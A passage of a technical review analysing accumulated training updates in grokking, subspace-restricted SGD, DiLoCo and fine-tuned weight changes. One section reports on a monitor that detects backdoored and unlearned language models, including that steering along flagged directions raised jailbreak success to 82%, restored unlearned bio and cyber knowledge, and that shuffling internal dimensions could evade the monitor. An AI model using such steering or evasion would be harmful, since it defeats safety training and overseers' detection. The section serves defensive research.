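Xu's split gives an estimate of how close. Assume again that the updates in a window are alike and that the gradient part is perpendicular to the weights. If the gradient supplies a share S of the squared movement along v₁, the cosine between v₁ and the weight vector satisfies

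cos² = 1 / (1 + √(S/(1 − S)))

The random comparison depends only on the number of attention weights, which Xu gives as 131,072 for Dyck and 2,359,296 for SCAN. (The SCAN figure is larger than the 1.5 million parameters Xu gives for the whole SCAN network.) With D weights, deleting two random directions typically removes a component √(2/D) times as long as the weight vector, which is 1/256 of its length for Dyck and about 1/1,090 for SCAN.

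| Task and stage | Gradient's share | Estimated cosine with the weights | Length removed, relative to random deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dyck, before grokking | 97.6% | 0.37 | 90 times |
| Dyck, at grokking | 5.3% | 0.90 | 230 times |
| Dyck, late | 87% | 0.53 | 140 times |
| SCAN, before grokking | 88.7% | 0.51 | 560 times |
| SCAN, at grokking | 0.2% | 0.98 | 1,060 times |
| SCAN, late | 2% | 0.94 | 1,020 times |

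*Estimates from the formula above. The last column counts only v₁, although Xu also deleted v₂.*

At grokking, deleting v₁ would leave the Dyck attention weights with about 44% of their length and the SCAN weights with about 21%. Even before grokking, when most of the movement comes from the gradient, the deletion would remove far more than the random control does. These are estimates, and they would change if the gradient part had its own component along the weights.

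Xu's random controls delete the same number of dimensions from the same weights, but this doesn't determine how much weight is lost. The controls therefore don't rule out an effect of weight length, although Xu argues that they do. Xu reports that the deletion is more than 4,000 times as damaging as the random one. If damage grew with the square of the distance moved, a deletion about 63 times as long as the random one could produce that ratio. In the Dyck network, a deletion of that length would need a cosine of only about 0.25 with the weights.

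In a SCAN network trained without weight decay, deleting the leading directions lowered accuracy by only 0.03. This also fits the simple reading, though Xu's explanation, that the updates had become very small, is possible too.

The first step is to report the cosine between v₁ and the weights, which takes one line of code to compute from the saved checkpoints. The deciding control would delete two random directions, tilted toward the weights until their cosines with the weights match those of v₁ and v₂. This would remove exactly as much of the weights as deleting v₁ and v₂, but the rest of each direction would be random. If it did equal damage, the leading directions would have no special role beyond lying near the weights. If deleting v₁ and v₂ did much more damage, the part of them that comes from the gradients would matter.

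*Weight Decay Regimes in Grokking Transformers* (Verma, 2026) used a similar control in a different experiment to separate the effect of the weights' content from that of their size. Replacing attention heads with freshly initialized ones changed how the heads later specialized, but clipping the weights to a matching length did not.

A deletion test of this form can't measure the importance of a direction perpendicular to the weights. The weights have no component in that direction, so the deletion doesn't change the network. Such a direction could still be essential to training if the network is about to learn something new along it.

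### What decay changes after grokking

To see what continued decay does, Xu resumed training a grokked Dyck network at four levels of weight decay.

| Weight decay | Test accuracy | Depth explained by a linear probe | Length of the parameter vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.973 | 98.7% | 40.4 |
| 0.5 | 0.972 | 89.8% | 17.7 |
| 1.0, unchanged | 0.982 | 85.1% | 15.3 |
| 2.0 | 0.985 | 70.9% | 14.3 |

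*A linear probe is a linear formula fitted to predict the nesting depth from the network's internal state. The third column is the share of the variation in depth that it explains.*

Weight decay at this stage changes the network's internal representation but hardly affects accuracy, although none of the runs that began without decay ever grokked. With more decay, a linear formula recovers the depth less well, but a small neural network still recovers about 99% of the variation at every level of decay. The information is therefore still present, but in a form that is harder to read. The experiment doesn't show that this change happens through movement along v₁, because decay acts on every weight.

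*Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) also supports the idea that decay removes weight the network isn't using. It measured a "null-space weight norm", the size of the part of the weights that has no local effect on the network's output. By epoch 300, this norm was lower in every modular-addition run with decay that grokked than in any run without decay. But no single early threshold predicted the outcome across training methods.

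### Fourier frequencies in modular arithmetic

Modular addition allows a more specific test, because researchers know how small transformers solve it. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out the algorithm for addition modulo 113. The network turns each number into a point on a circle, using sines and cosines at a few frequencies k. It combines the points for a and b with trigonometric identities, then gives each possible answer c a score made up of terms of the form

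cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113)

Every such term reaches its maximum when c is the correct sum. Their main network relied on the frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. Removing those five reduced performance to chance, while removing the other 95% of frequencies slightly improved it. This test is convincing because the harmless deletion removed far more frequencies than the damaging one.

Xu (2026), in *Spectral Edge Dynamics Reveal Functional Modes of Learning*, looks for such frequencies in the update directions of grokked networks that do arithmetic modulo 97. Xu moves the attention weights slightly along one of these directions, records the squared change in the network's internal state for every pair of inputs, and averages it over all pairs with the same sum modulo 97. This gives 97 numbers. A Fourier transform splits their variation into 48 frequencies, and the score F is the strongest frequency's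 share of that variation.

For addition, the three leading directions score 0.33, 0.16 and 0.40, at frequencies 26, 26 and 25. The next two score 0.18 at frequency 8 and 0.12 at frequency 26. Xu compares these values with 0.021, the share of each frequency when the variation is spread evenly. But F is the largest of 48 shares, and in pure noise the largest share averages

(1 + ½ + ⅓ + … + 1/48) / 48 = 0.093

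The scores of 0.33 and 0.40 are still far above noise. The score of 0.16 is less than twice the noise average and lower than the score of the fourth direction, which Xu counts as background.

For multiplication, grouping the pairs by their product produces scores of at most 0.11, close to noise. However, every nonzero number modulo 97 is a power of 5, so multiplying two numbers means adding their exponents modulo 96. When Xu groups the pairs by the sum of their exponents, all three leading directions peak at frequency 29, and the first direction's score rises from 0.054 to 0.32. Using the exponents for addition cuts the scores to between a fifth and a third of their original values. The response therefore reflects the structure of each operation.

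For the other two operations, the leading directions score no better than the background directions. For subtraction, they peak at three different frequencies, and both groups average about 0.16, which Xu reports as a negative result. For a² + b², Xu tried five ways of applying the Fourier transform and found scores of only 0.10 to 0.15. A regression on products of additive and multiplicative waves explains 16% of the response, compared with 4% without the products. Xu takes this as a sign that the network combines addition and multiplication, since a² + b² = (a + b)² − 2ab.

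The addition and multiplication results are clear, but they may reflect the trained network rather than the update directions. If a network computes with waves of frequency 26, almost any change to its weights could produce a response at that frequency. The background direction that also peaks at 26 supports this explanation. The weight vector should be tested in the same way, because these runs used a weight decay of 1.0. If decay produces much of the leading direction after grokking, moving along that direction mostly rescales the attention weights, which would also produce a wave-like response in a network that computes with waves.

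Elsewhere in the same paper, Xu used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a network's internal state into many candidate features, to test whether two leading directions disturbed the same features. Among the 20 features that each direction affected most, the overlap was 0.25 to 0.60, where 1 would mean identical sets. This was far above the 0.02 expected for sets drawn at random. But when Xu used random directions in the same networks as a control, their average overlaps were 0.30 to 0.83, and the apparent effect vanished. The same control for F would need only random directions, the weight vector and the existing code.

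Xu also argues that the update directions match the frequencies that earlier work found in trained networks, and cites Nanda and colleagues for frequency 25 in addition modulo 97. But the frequencies that Nanda and colleagues analyzed in detail were for addition modulo 113 and don't include 25. Frequencies can also differ between networks trained on the same problem. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) describes a competition among the frequencies in each neuron, where the one that comes to dominate depends on its size and phase at initialization. A match is therefore meaningful only when the update directions and the weight frequencies come from the same network.

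Xu's frequency profiles come from checkpoints after grokking, when the network already contains the finished algorithm. Showing that the updates select these frequencies during learning would also require finding the match before the network generalizes. The test would be even harder to apply to a language model, because nobody knows in advance which functions of the text should replace the waves.

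## Experiments that restrict or amplify part of the update

Most of the evidence so far is correlational, showing only that a direction stands out at about the time a network learns something. Nearly everything changes early in training, so this can happen even if the direction plays no part in the learning. Intervention experiments test whether the direction matters by removing it from every update, or by allowing updates only along it, and checking whether the network still learns. Restricting an update usually changes its length too, so these experiments need careful controls.

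### Three directions in the attention layers

Xu ran a test of this kind on the small transformers that learn arithmetic modulo 97. At each step, Xu took the three leading directions of recent gradients for the 131,072 attention weights, which scored highly on the centroid measure. Some runs removed these directions, and others kept only these. Two more conditions did the same with three random directions, redrawn at every step. The embeddings, feed-forward layers and output layer trained normally throughout.

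| Attention directions | Addition, gradient restricted | Addition, update restricted | Multiplication, update restricted |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 3,358 | 3,342 | 3,208 |
| Leading three removed | 3,300 | 2,758 | 2,942 |
| Only leading three kept | 1,525 | 1,683 | 1,692 |
| Random three removed | 3,358 | 3,417 | 3,208 |
| Only random three kept | 1,425 | 1,467 | 1,567 |

*Average step at which test accuracy reached 98%, over three seeds.*

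The first column shows the cleaner experiment, because Xu restricted the gradient before AdamW processed it. Keeping only the leading three directions made grokking 2.20 times faster, but keeping three random ones made it 2.36 times faster. Removing the leading three had almost no effect. Xu concludes that the speedup depends on how many directions are kept, not which ones.

Removing the leading directions from AdamW's finished update, rather than from the gradient, appeared to speed up grokking on addition by 1.21 times. The speedup disappeared when Xu restricted the gradient instead, so it is weak evidence that these directions hold the network back. Xu attributes it to AdamW's running averages, which were computed from the full gradient and so still carried information about the removed directions. Step length could also explain the speedup, because removing the leading directions shortens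 a finished update, whereas AdamW rescales a restricted gradient.

The length of the steps is another reason to doubt that three is a special number of directions. Keeping three random directions out of 131,072 leaves a vector with about √(3/131,072), or 0.5%, of its length. Xu's restriction therefore made the attention weights' steps about 200 times shorter than usual, each in a new random direction. Unless something rescaled them, 1,467 such steps add up to less than a fifth of one ordinary step. The attention layers were effectively frozen at their starting weights, and the network grokked more than twice as fast.

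When the gradient is restricted instead, AdamW's division by √ν restores much of the step's length, but the restricted gradient has a cosine of only 0.005 with the full one. The attention weights therefore moved almost at random while weight decay shrank them, and grokking came at about the same time. In both versions, the attention layers could learn very little from their gradients. Grokking was also faster with random directions than with the leading three in eight of nine matched runs, and equally fast in the ninth. Xu attributes the difference to variation between seeds, but we would expect it if grokking is faster when attention learns less.

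The experiment lacks a run with the attention weights frozen. If that run also grokked at around step 1,450, the experiment would show that the other layers can learn the task, but would provide little evidence about the rank of the update. Xu repeated three of the conditions on one seed without weight decay, and none of those runs grokked within 8,000 steps.

Redrawing the random directions also makes the restriction weaker than it appears. Over 1,425 steps, the random sets cover about 4,275 directions, and the restricted gradient still points in the same direction as the full gradient on average. When the directions are fixed, the number needed depends on which ones are used. *Understanding Gradient Descent through the Training Jacobian* (2024) restricted a network to directions chosen by how training stretches or shrinks small changes to the initial parameters. About 300 directions were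 enough when training strongly shrank changes along them, but about 4,000 were needed when training left those changes at nearly their original size.

### Steps confined to the steepest directions

A larger set of experiments restricts movement according to the curvature of the loss. *Gradient Descent Happens in a Tiny Subspace* (2018) found that the gradient soon lies mostly in the few directions where the loss curves most steeply, and that these directions change slowly. It suggested that learning may also happen in these directions.

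Song, Ahn and Yun (2025), in *Does SGD Really Happen in Tiny Subspaces?*, tested that inference on three small classifiers: a fully connected network and a convolutional network for images, and a transformer for sentences. They defined the steep directions as the top eigenvectors of the Hessian, one per class, which gave ten for the image tasks and two for the sentence task. They trained each network with SGD until the share of the gradient's length in those directions, measured as a running average, passed 0.95. This leaves about 10% of the squared length in other directions. They then continued training in three ways, recalculating the steep directions at every step.

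Ordinary SGD kept reducing the training loss. Steps confined to the steep directions stopped reducing it, and over a long run the loss slowly rose. Steps with the steep directions removed worked as well as ordinary SGD, even though they discarded most of each gradient. The networks still had room to improve when training switched to the modified steps, since training accuracy was about 53% for the convolutional network and 69% for the transformer.

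The result is surprising because, for a very small step, the fall in the loss depends on the inner product of the step and the gradient. Confining the step to the steep directions preserves about 90% of that product. Song and colleagues explain the discrepancy with a two-parameter loss:

L(x, y) = ½(1000x² + y²)

At each step, SGD picks L + 100xy or L − 100xy at random to simulate batch noise. The noise keeps pushing x away from zero, and the steep slope pushes it back. At x = 0.01 and y = 0.5, the gradient of L is (10, 0.5), which points almost entirely along the x-axis (cosine 0.999), but nearly all the remaining distance to the minimum is along y.

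At their learning rate of 0.0001, a typical step from around this point moves x by about 0.005, while y falls by only 0.00005 on average. The average cosine between a step and the useful direction is therefore about 0.01, as in the worked case used throughout. After 1,000 steps, y has fallen by about 0.048, but x is only about 0.016 from its starting value. Movement in x dominates each gradient but mostly cancels over many steps, while the small decreases in y accumulate. Restricting the steps to x leaves y unchanged.

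Two measurements on the real networks support this account. When Song and colleagues confined steps to the steep directions, the weights stayed close to the switching point, but they moved much farther under the other two methods. When they switched from SGD to full-batch gradient descent, the gradient's alignment with the steep directions vanished almost immediately. It returned just as quickly when they switched back, so batch noise was causing the alignment. At larger learning rates, full-batch gradients also align with the steep directions because of oscillations that central flows average out, but steps confined to those directions still fail.

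*Worker Disagreement Reveals Sharp Directions in Local SGD* (Dimlioglu, Topollai and Choromanska, 2026) repeated the experiment on accumulated updates. Four copies of a network each took five SGD steps on separate data and were then averaged to give the next starting point. On three similar small classifiers, training stalled or diverged when only the part of the averaged update along sharp directions was kept. When that part was removed, training was about as fast as before, and sometimes slightly faster.

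These experiments make it less likely that useful drift runs along the steepest directions, but they don't identify a single drift direction, because removing ten directions from a network with tens of thousands of parameters leaves almost the whole space available.

### What the steep part of a step does

Movement along the steep directions still seems to keep the network in regions where its step size is stable. *Accelerating Neural Network Training Along Sharp and Flat Directions* (2025) reproduced the main result, then removed the steep directions from the updates from the start of training. The networks often matched or beat ordinary SGD in accuracy, but at larger learning rates many runs diverged early. Song and colleagues observed that sharpness, the largest curvature of the loss, rises faster than usual when updates exclude the steep directions and falls when updates include only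 those directions.

*BSFA* (2025) scaled each part of the update separately after 4,000 steps. Scaling the part along the steep directions hardly changed how quickly the loss fell, but scaling the rest changed it markedly.

Momentum and Adam change this balance within a single step. Song and colleagues calculated an effective learning rate for each part of the gradient, which is the distance a step moves along that part divided by the part's length.

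| Full-batch optimizer | Steep directions | All other directions |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | 0.0100 | 0.0100 |
| Gradient descent, momentum | 0.0070 | 0.0828 |
| Adam, no momentum | 0.0325 | 0.4672 |
| Adam, momentum | 0.0004 | 2.6639 |

*Averages over the first 1,000 steps of the sentence transformer. The base learning rate was 0.01 for gradient descent and 0.001 for Adam.*

The momentum figures are close to what simple arithmetic predicts. Momentum that sums past gradients with β = 0.9 multiplies a steady gradient by 10 and one that flips sign every step by 0.53, so the predicted rates are 0.1 and 0.0053, respectively. Summing over many steps would cancel the flipping part even without momentum.

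### Amplifying slow gradients

Lee, Kang and colleagues (2024), in *Grokfast*, amplified the persistent part of the gradient instead of removing anything. They treated each parameter's gradients as a signal over time and proposed that the slow part produces generalization and the fast part produces memorization. Their simplest version stores the last 100 gradients and passes the optimizer

ĝ = g + 5 × (average of the last 100 gradients)

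Lee and colleagues tested the filter on a 423,000-parameter transformer learning multiplication modulo 97. Validation accuracy reached 95% after 39,890 steps without the filter and after 2,940 steps with it, 13.57 times faster. Applying the filter only after step 500, when the network had memorized its training set, cut the time to 1,920 steps. Combining the original version with a weight decay of 0.01 gave a total speedup of about 50 times. They chose the window of 100 and the gain of 5 from a grid of 28 combinations.

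The filter multiplies a steady gradient by six but independent noise in a single step by only about 1.16, so each step's signal-to-noise ratio is about five times as high. Over a period much longer than 100 steps, however, each gradient, including its noise, contributes six times its original value to the sum. If the gradients stayed the same, the accumulated update would be six times as long under SGD, and about five times as long under Adam, which divides by the size of the filtered gradient. The filter therefore speeds up movement along the accumulated direction without improving that direction. A baseline with five times the learning rate would be a useful control, though its steps would also be noisier.

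When Lee and colleagues discarded the current gradient after step 500 and used only the slow part, the amplified average, the network failed to converge. The average reflects the slope about 50 steps earlier. On a steep valley wall, where each step should bring the parameters a tenth of the way back to the floor, such a late correction overshoots. This would explain why the fast part is necessary even if it contributes little to the long-run displacement.

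Lee and colleagues also report that the accelerated network finished 16 times closer to its starting weights, but their distances can't all be right. For the accelerated runs, the table lists 7.7 from the start to memorization, 15.3 from memorization to generalization, and 35.8 from start to finish, which is more than the two stages combined. The numbers would be consistent if they were squared distances, and the accelerated network would then finish 4 times closer. The movements before and after memorization would also have a cosine of roughly 0.6, compared with 0.1 in the baseline. The baseline's endpoint is at 300,000 steps, long after it generalized, so some of its extra distance was probably unrelated to learning the task.

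Later work shows that transforming gradients can speed up grokking even without averaging them over time. *NeuralGrok* (2025) trains a small auxiliary network to transform each gradient, and adjusts this network according to how well the resulting step works on a separate part of the training data. The network's only input is the current gradient, so it doesn't explicitly pick out the slow part.

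### Accumulated updates used as gradients

DiLoCo, a method for training one language model across poorly connected data centers, uses accumulated updates directly. Each of R workers starts from the same parameters θ and takes H steps with AdamW on its own data. Worker r ends at θ_r and computes

Δ_r = θ − θ_r

which is its accumulated update with the sign reversed, so that it can play the part of a gradient. The workers average their Δ_r to get s, and an outer optimizer then takes one step. *SNOO* (2025) writes that step, SGD with Nesterov momentum, as

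b ← μb + s, then θ ← θ − γ(μb + s)

where γ is the outer learning rate and μ the outer momentum. With γ = 1 and μ = 0, this just averages the workers' parameters. With momentum, anything in s that persists from round to round grows by a factor of 1/(1−μ), or ten at μ = 0.9.

The outer step can help even with a single worker, where the method amounts to ordinary training plus amplified accumulated updates. *MuLoCo* (Thérien, Huang and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work in which single-worker DiLoCo consistently beat AdamW alone. In its own tests at 3.1 billion parameters, a single-worker version with Muon as the inner optimizer beat both Muon and AdamW alone. The baselines were tuned extensively, so a poorly chosen learning rate is unlikely to explain the improvement. However, the outer step amplifies whatever persists across updates, including any drift due to weight decay.

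### How far the workers agree

DiLoCo also happens to provide the held-out comparison that trajectory PCA lacks, because the cosine between two workers' accumulated updates doesn't suffer from circularity.

A cosine near zero between two workers' accumulated updates doesn't rule out a common drift. If each step has a cosine of 0.01 with a direction that both workers share, and their noise is independent, the cosine between the accumulated updates is the square of each update's cosine with that direction.

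| Steps per round H | Cosine with the shared direction | Cosine between two workers |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.03 | 0.0008 |
| 30 | 0.05 | 0.003 |
| 100 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| 500 | 0.22 | 0.05 |

*Calculated from the square-root-of-N formula.*

With 30 or 100 steps per round, the workers' updates would look almost perpendicular, but the outer optimizer could still accumulate the part they share over hundreds of rounds. In practice, a one-billion-parameter model trained with 30 steps per round, using the variant in *Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication* (2025), reached a loss of 2.48, compared with 2.49 for fully synchronized training.

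*Cosine-Gated Adam-Decay* (2026) notes that shorter windows give noisier accumulated updates, which is consistent with the table. *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?* (2026) says that longer windows let the workers drift apart, leaving their average less aligned with the update that synchronized training would make. These findings can both be true because a longer window reduces random error but also means that the workers compute gradients at increasingly different points.

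Curvature affects which differences grow with the window. Dimlioglu and colleagues derive the variance of a worker's deviation from the average along a direction of curvature λ:

η²(1 − 1/R) σ² [1 + (1−ηλ)² + … + (1−ηλ)^(2(H−1))]

Here σ² is the gradient noise along that direction, which they assume grows at least in proportion to λ. As an example, a steep direction might have ηλ = 0.1 and a flat one ηλ = 0.001, with σ² proportional to λ. After 5 steps, the steep direction has 69 times the variance of the flat one. After 500 steps it has only 1.7 times as much, because the slope keeps pulling the workers back along the steep direction. The directions in which workers disagree most after a few steps are therefore a poor guide to those in which they disagree most after a long window.

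Belilovsky, Horoi and colleagues (2026), in *How Inner Optimizers Shape Replica Scaling*, measured this noise directly in a 178-million-parameter language model. They ran 64 copies from one checkpoint on different data and computed an anisotropy a, which is 0 when noise is equal in all directions. For AdamW, a was 35 after one step and 11 after 30 steps. For Muon, it was 3.8 and 3.3. The typical chance cosine between two unrelated updates is √(1 + a²) times the usual estimate, which assumes equal noise in all directions. AdamW's noise floor was therefore about 35 times that estimate for single steps and 11 times for 30-step sums. If noise were as uneven in a block of 3.1 million weights, the floor would rise from 0.00045 to about 0.016 for single steps and 0.005 for 30-step sums, so held-out cosines need to be compared with a noise floor measured from the run itself.

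The loss was also sharply curved along AdamW's noisiest single-step directions. With 64 workers, its curvature along them was 460 to 730 times that along random directions. This agrees with Song and colleagues' finding that noise makes sharply curved directions prominent, and it could explain why AdamW's noise becomes more even over 30 steps.

Most of the increase in loss from adding workers appears even with one step per round. At a fixed total batch size, Belilovsky and colleagues found that AdamW with 64 workers had a loss 11% higher than synchronized training at 30 steps per round and 10% higher at one step per round, though the two tests used different outer optimizers. With one step per round, the workers have no time to drift apart, but each worker still rescales its own noisy gradient before averaging, which isn't equivalent to rescaling the average. Thérien and colleagues report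 that Muon's accumulated updates stay better aligned than AdamW's as the number of workers grows.

Weakening the strongest patterns in the averaged update can also improve training. IsoLoCo, a variant of DiLoCo, replaces all the singular values of each weight matrix's averaged update with their mean before the outer step. In a 512-million-parameter model with 64 workers, Belilovsky and colleagues found that this reduced the loss from 2.849 to 2.702. The largest patterns in an accumulated update can therefore be larger than is useful, even after averaging over workers and steps. However, IsoLoCo equalizes patterns within each matrix's update, so this result doesn't show whether a direction that persists across many rounds helps the network learn.

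## What the total weight change of a fine-tuned model encodes

Fine-tuning continues training an existing model on new, usually narrower data. As in any window of training, the final weights minus the starting weights equal the sum of all the updates in the run. When a developer publishes both sets of weights, anyone can compute this sum without the training data or intermediate checkpoints.

*Editing Models with Task Arithmetic* (2022) called the difference a task vector, τ, and added it to models of the same architecture with a scaling factor λ:

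θ_new = θ + λτ

Adding τ to the original model with λ = 1 only reproduces the fine-tuned one. Other combinations are more informative because they produce weights that training never reached. Subtracting τ can remove an unwanted behavior, and adding the vectors of several tasks can produce one model that performs them all. *Editing models with task arithmetic* therefore describes τ as a direction in weight space along which performance on the task improves. But the vectors can interfere with one another. *Escaping Optimization Stagnation* (2025) says that a merged model should ideally match separately fine-tuned ones, but that existing ways of combining vectors have not achieved this.

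Task vectors show that the whole sum carries a behavior. Finding out which part of the sum carries it requires a decomposition.

### The SVD of one matrix and the SVD of a run

The SVDs in earlier sections took a series of updates or displacements, each flattened into one long vector. Most work on fine-tuned models instead decomposes the change in a single weight matrix, ΔW, with its rows and columns intact:

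ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each term detects one pattern v in the layer's input and adds one pattern u to the layer's output. The calculation uses only the first and last checkpoints, so it can't show when or how steadily the change built up.

A random walk has a first-component share of 81% because its successive displacements overlap. ΔW is a single sum, so noise does not give it a dominant direction in this way. If ΔW is an n-by-n matrix of independent noise, its largest singular value is about 2√n times the standard deviation of one entry, and the length of the whole matrix is n times that standard deviation. The top direction therefore has about 2/√n of the length. For n = 4,096, a common width in models with about 8 billion parameters, this is 3.1% of the length and 0.1% of the squared length, regardless of how many steps went into the sum.

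Because the baseline is so low, the SVD of one matrix can find a weak signal early if the signal has rank one. Suppose each step has a cosine of 0.01 with a fixed pair uvᵀ, as in the worked case, and the noise is spread evenly over the matrix. After 200 steps, the sum's cosine with the signal is only 0.14, but the signal has a length of 2, while the largest singular value of the noise is only 0.44. Random-matrix theory therefore predicts a cosine of about 0.99 between the signal and the top pair u₁v₁ᵀ.

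Real training can produce a large singular value without any such signal. The gradient for one token is the product δxᵀ, where x is the layer's input and δ is the error signal at its output. If most inputs share a strong common component, the gradients add up to a prominent direction along that component even when δ is random. The baseline is also much higher for LoRA, a fine-tuning method that limits each matrix's change to a low rank. At rank 8, the top direction must have at least an eighth of the change's squared length.

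### Detecting what fine-tuning added

*Watch the Weights* (Zhong and Raghunathan, 2025) uses these directions to monitor fine-tuned language models. In each layer, the method decomposes the changes in the two matrices that write to the model's internal state and keeps the 20 leading output patterns u from each. It then records the lowest and highest cosine between the internal state and each u over a set of ordinary conversations. It flags any later input that produces a cosine outside one of these ranges. The method needs no examples of the behavior it is meant to catch.

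In the extreme case where gradient descent fits a single fixed input v, every step changes the matrix by some vector times vᵀ, so the total change has rank one after any number of steps. Adam also produces a rank-one change if we ignore ε, but its rescaling replaces v with the signs of v's entries.

The main tests used models with backdoors, which are hidden trigger phrases that make a model comply with requests it would normally refuse. Other tests used models that outside researchers had trained to "unlearn" a subject.

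| Fine-tuning | Relevant inputs flagged | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Backdoor, reinforcement learning (five models) | 99.8% | 0.7% |
| Backdoor, full fine-tuning (three trigger types) | 93–100% | 0.6% |
| Backdoor, LoRA (four trigger types) | 100% | 0.2–0.4% |
| Backdoor, LoRA with multiple triggers | 67% | 0.2% |
| Unlearning Harry Potter | 91% | 1.8% |
| Unlearning harmful content | 95% | 0.9% |
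| Unlearning biological and cyber hazards | 36% | 0.7% |

*Flags raised by the end of the model's reply. False alarms are for ordinary conversations.*

Zhong and Raghunathan summarize the backdoor results as 93% to 100%, which leaves out the 67% case. They attribute that case to its trigger words, which included "2024" and "OpenAI" and were common in the ordinary conversations. But when they retrained the model with invented trigger words, the rate rose only to 70%.

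For two of the three trigger types in full fine-tuning, the method flagged every triggered prompt by step 100, although the backdoors took about 250 steps to mature. The accumulated update may therefore reveal a behavior before the model shows it reliably. However, odd trigger strings might produce extreme cosines in almost any model. Running the same strings through a cleanly fine-tuned model would test this. The conditions were also favorable, since half of the training examples contained a trigger.

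Trigger detection is less reliable without subtracting the original weights. When Zhong and Raghunathan decomposed the final weights of the five reinforcement-learning models instead of the weight change, they still caught every trigger in two models. In another, they caught only 7%, with a false-alarm rate near 10%.

Steering experiments provide causal evidence. Removing the component of the internal state along a flagged direction,

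a → a − (a·u)u,

restored 77% of one model's unlearned performance on a biology test and 39% on a cybersecurity test. In a model trained to block harmful content, the same operation plus a short prompt prefix raised the success rate of attacks from 9.6% to 82%. The Harry Potter model mostly resisted steering. These directions therefore do affect behavior, at least in some models, and attackers can use them as well as defenders.

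Zhong and Raghunathan also looked for unknown behaviors in three publicly released chat models by having a language model describe the conversations that scored highest and lowest along each direction. The number of directions related to a behavior did not reliably track how often a model showed it. Qwen 2.5 had 26 emoji directions and used emoji in 50% of replies to suitable prompts. OLMo had one and used emoji in 26%, while Llama 3.1 had two and used them in only 6%. The number of directions did not reliably track the amount of training data either. Political content made up 2% to 4% of OLMo's fine-tuning data but produced no political direction, whereas prompts for the image generator Midjourney made up about 0.1% and produced three.

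The method can only uncover behaviors that occur in the conversations it monitors. An adversary could also evade it by shuffling the model's internal dimensions, which would make the subtraction meaningless. However, this would make the weight change noticeably larger, so it would be easy to spot.

### One direction per matrix in reinforcement learning

Cai, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models*, studied models trained by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics. They kept only the top term σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ of each matrix's change, rescaled it to the length of the full change and added it to the original model. The resulting models had, on average, 99.17% of the fully trained models' accuracy.

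The abstract describes this as over 99% of the performance gains, but the 99.17% figure is a share of the trained model's total accuracy. If the original model scores 60 and the trained one 80, 99.17% of the trained accuracy is 79.3, which is about 97% of the gain.

Cai and colleagues also applied the procedure to other training methods.

| Training method | Average length of ΔW | Share of length in top direction | Relative accuracy with that direction alone |
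|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning (DAPO) | 0.01 | 19.3% | 100% |
| Preference optimization (DPO) | 0.79 | 11.4% | 62% |
| Online distillation | 1.46 | 10.5% | 56% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 10.75 | 7.7% | 2.5% |
| Offline distillation | 21.24 | 12.6% | 1.5% |

*Accuracy on the MATH-500 test, relative to the fully trained model, after rescaling the direction to the full length of ΔW.*

In all five methods, the top direction's share of the weight change is well above the 3.1% that noise would give, and offline distillation has the second-largest share and the worst accuracy. These results count against the paper's conclusion that one-direction dominance is distinctive of reinforcement learning. Accuracy falls steadily as the length of the weight change grows, rather than following the top direction's share. Rescaling puts the entire length into one direction, which is harmless when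 the length is 0.01 but could overwhelm a matrix when it is 10 or 20.

This seems to have happened to the supervised model. It started from Qwen3-8B-Base, which scores 62% on MATH-500 after only 5% of a reinforcement-learning run. The modified update left the supervised model with 2.5% of its trained accuracy, so it damaged abilities the model already had rather than just failing to add a skill. The comparison therefore doesn't establish that supervised fine-tuning spreads its useful changes over more directions. Adding each top direction at several smaller lengths would be a fairer test.

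Rescaling also affects how to interpret the reinforcement-learning result, because the top direction has only 19.3% of the length of ΔW and rescaling multiplies it by about five. Cai and colleagues found that accuracy rose as they lengthened the direction and peaked at about 0.7 of the full length, some 3.6 times the original. If the rest of ΔW were only noise, the direction should work at its original length, because that is how far the trained model moved along it. Several other leading directions also improved reasoning substantially when used alone. The other directions must therefore contribute to the trained model's ability, even though moving much farther along the first can make up for their absence.

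Ye, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Implicit Reward Overfitting and the Low-rank Dynamics in RLVR*, agree that the top direction is too short to have an effect without rescaling. They also tested what else the rescaled direction changes. In a 32-billion-parameter model, keeping only that direction lowered an instruction-following score from 53.4 to 46.7, a safety score from 86.6 to 82.2, and knowledge scores by three to four points. Most of the other models also declined, though one got better at following instructions. Another, whose training had included supervised stages, improved on three of the four tests.

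Ye and colleagues conclude that the discarded directions preserve these other abilities, but the original model had most of those abilities before reinforcement learning began. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scores 78.3 on the safety test. If it was the starting point for the 7-billion-parameter reasoning model in the same table, as the names suggest, adding the single direction lowered its score to 73.2. The fivefold enlargement may have caused this drop, and a random direction of the same length would be a useful control.

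They also argue that the weaker directions can't be noise, because their singular values drop quickly at first and then fall almost linearly in model after model. But a square matrix of pure noise has nearly the same profile, lacking only the separate spike at the top. The need for rescaling is better evidence that the weaker directions matter.

Ye and colleagues also restricted the accumulated update during training. Every ten steps, they replaced each matrix's total change with its top term and continued training from there. On an arithmetic game, two models trained this way earned much lower training rewards than with ordinary training but had similar test accuracy. This is stronger evidence than editing a finished model, because the restricted runs had to learn through the remaining directions. The same procedure markedly reduced safety scores.

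A second training run on the same data produced a different direction. Ye and colleagues trained a rank-one LoRA version and compared its weight change with the top term of the change from full fine-tuning. The cosine between them was near zero in every layer. For two rank-one matrices, this cosine is the product of the cosine between their output patterns and the cosine between their input patterns, so a mismatch in either one can bring it near zero. The output patterns agreed better than the input patterns. Reinforcement learning may favor particular outputs, but reasoning apparently has no unique direction in weight space.

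### Predicting later weights from early ones

If the weight change grows steadily along a fixed direction, early training should predict the rest. Cai and colleagues fitted the top directions at early checkpoints to the model's accuracy, then extrapolated to the weights expected at full accuracy.

| Algorithm | After 40% of training | Extrapolated from there | Fully trained | Remaining gain recovered |
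|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAPO | 46.3 | 53.3 | 53.4 | 99% |
| GRPO | 45.3 | 49.4 | 51.5 | 66% |
| RLOO | 46.4 | 48.5 | 50.8 | 47% |

*Average accuracy of Qwen3-8B on six reasoning tests.*

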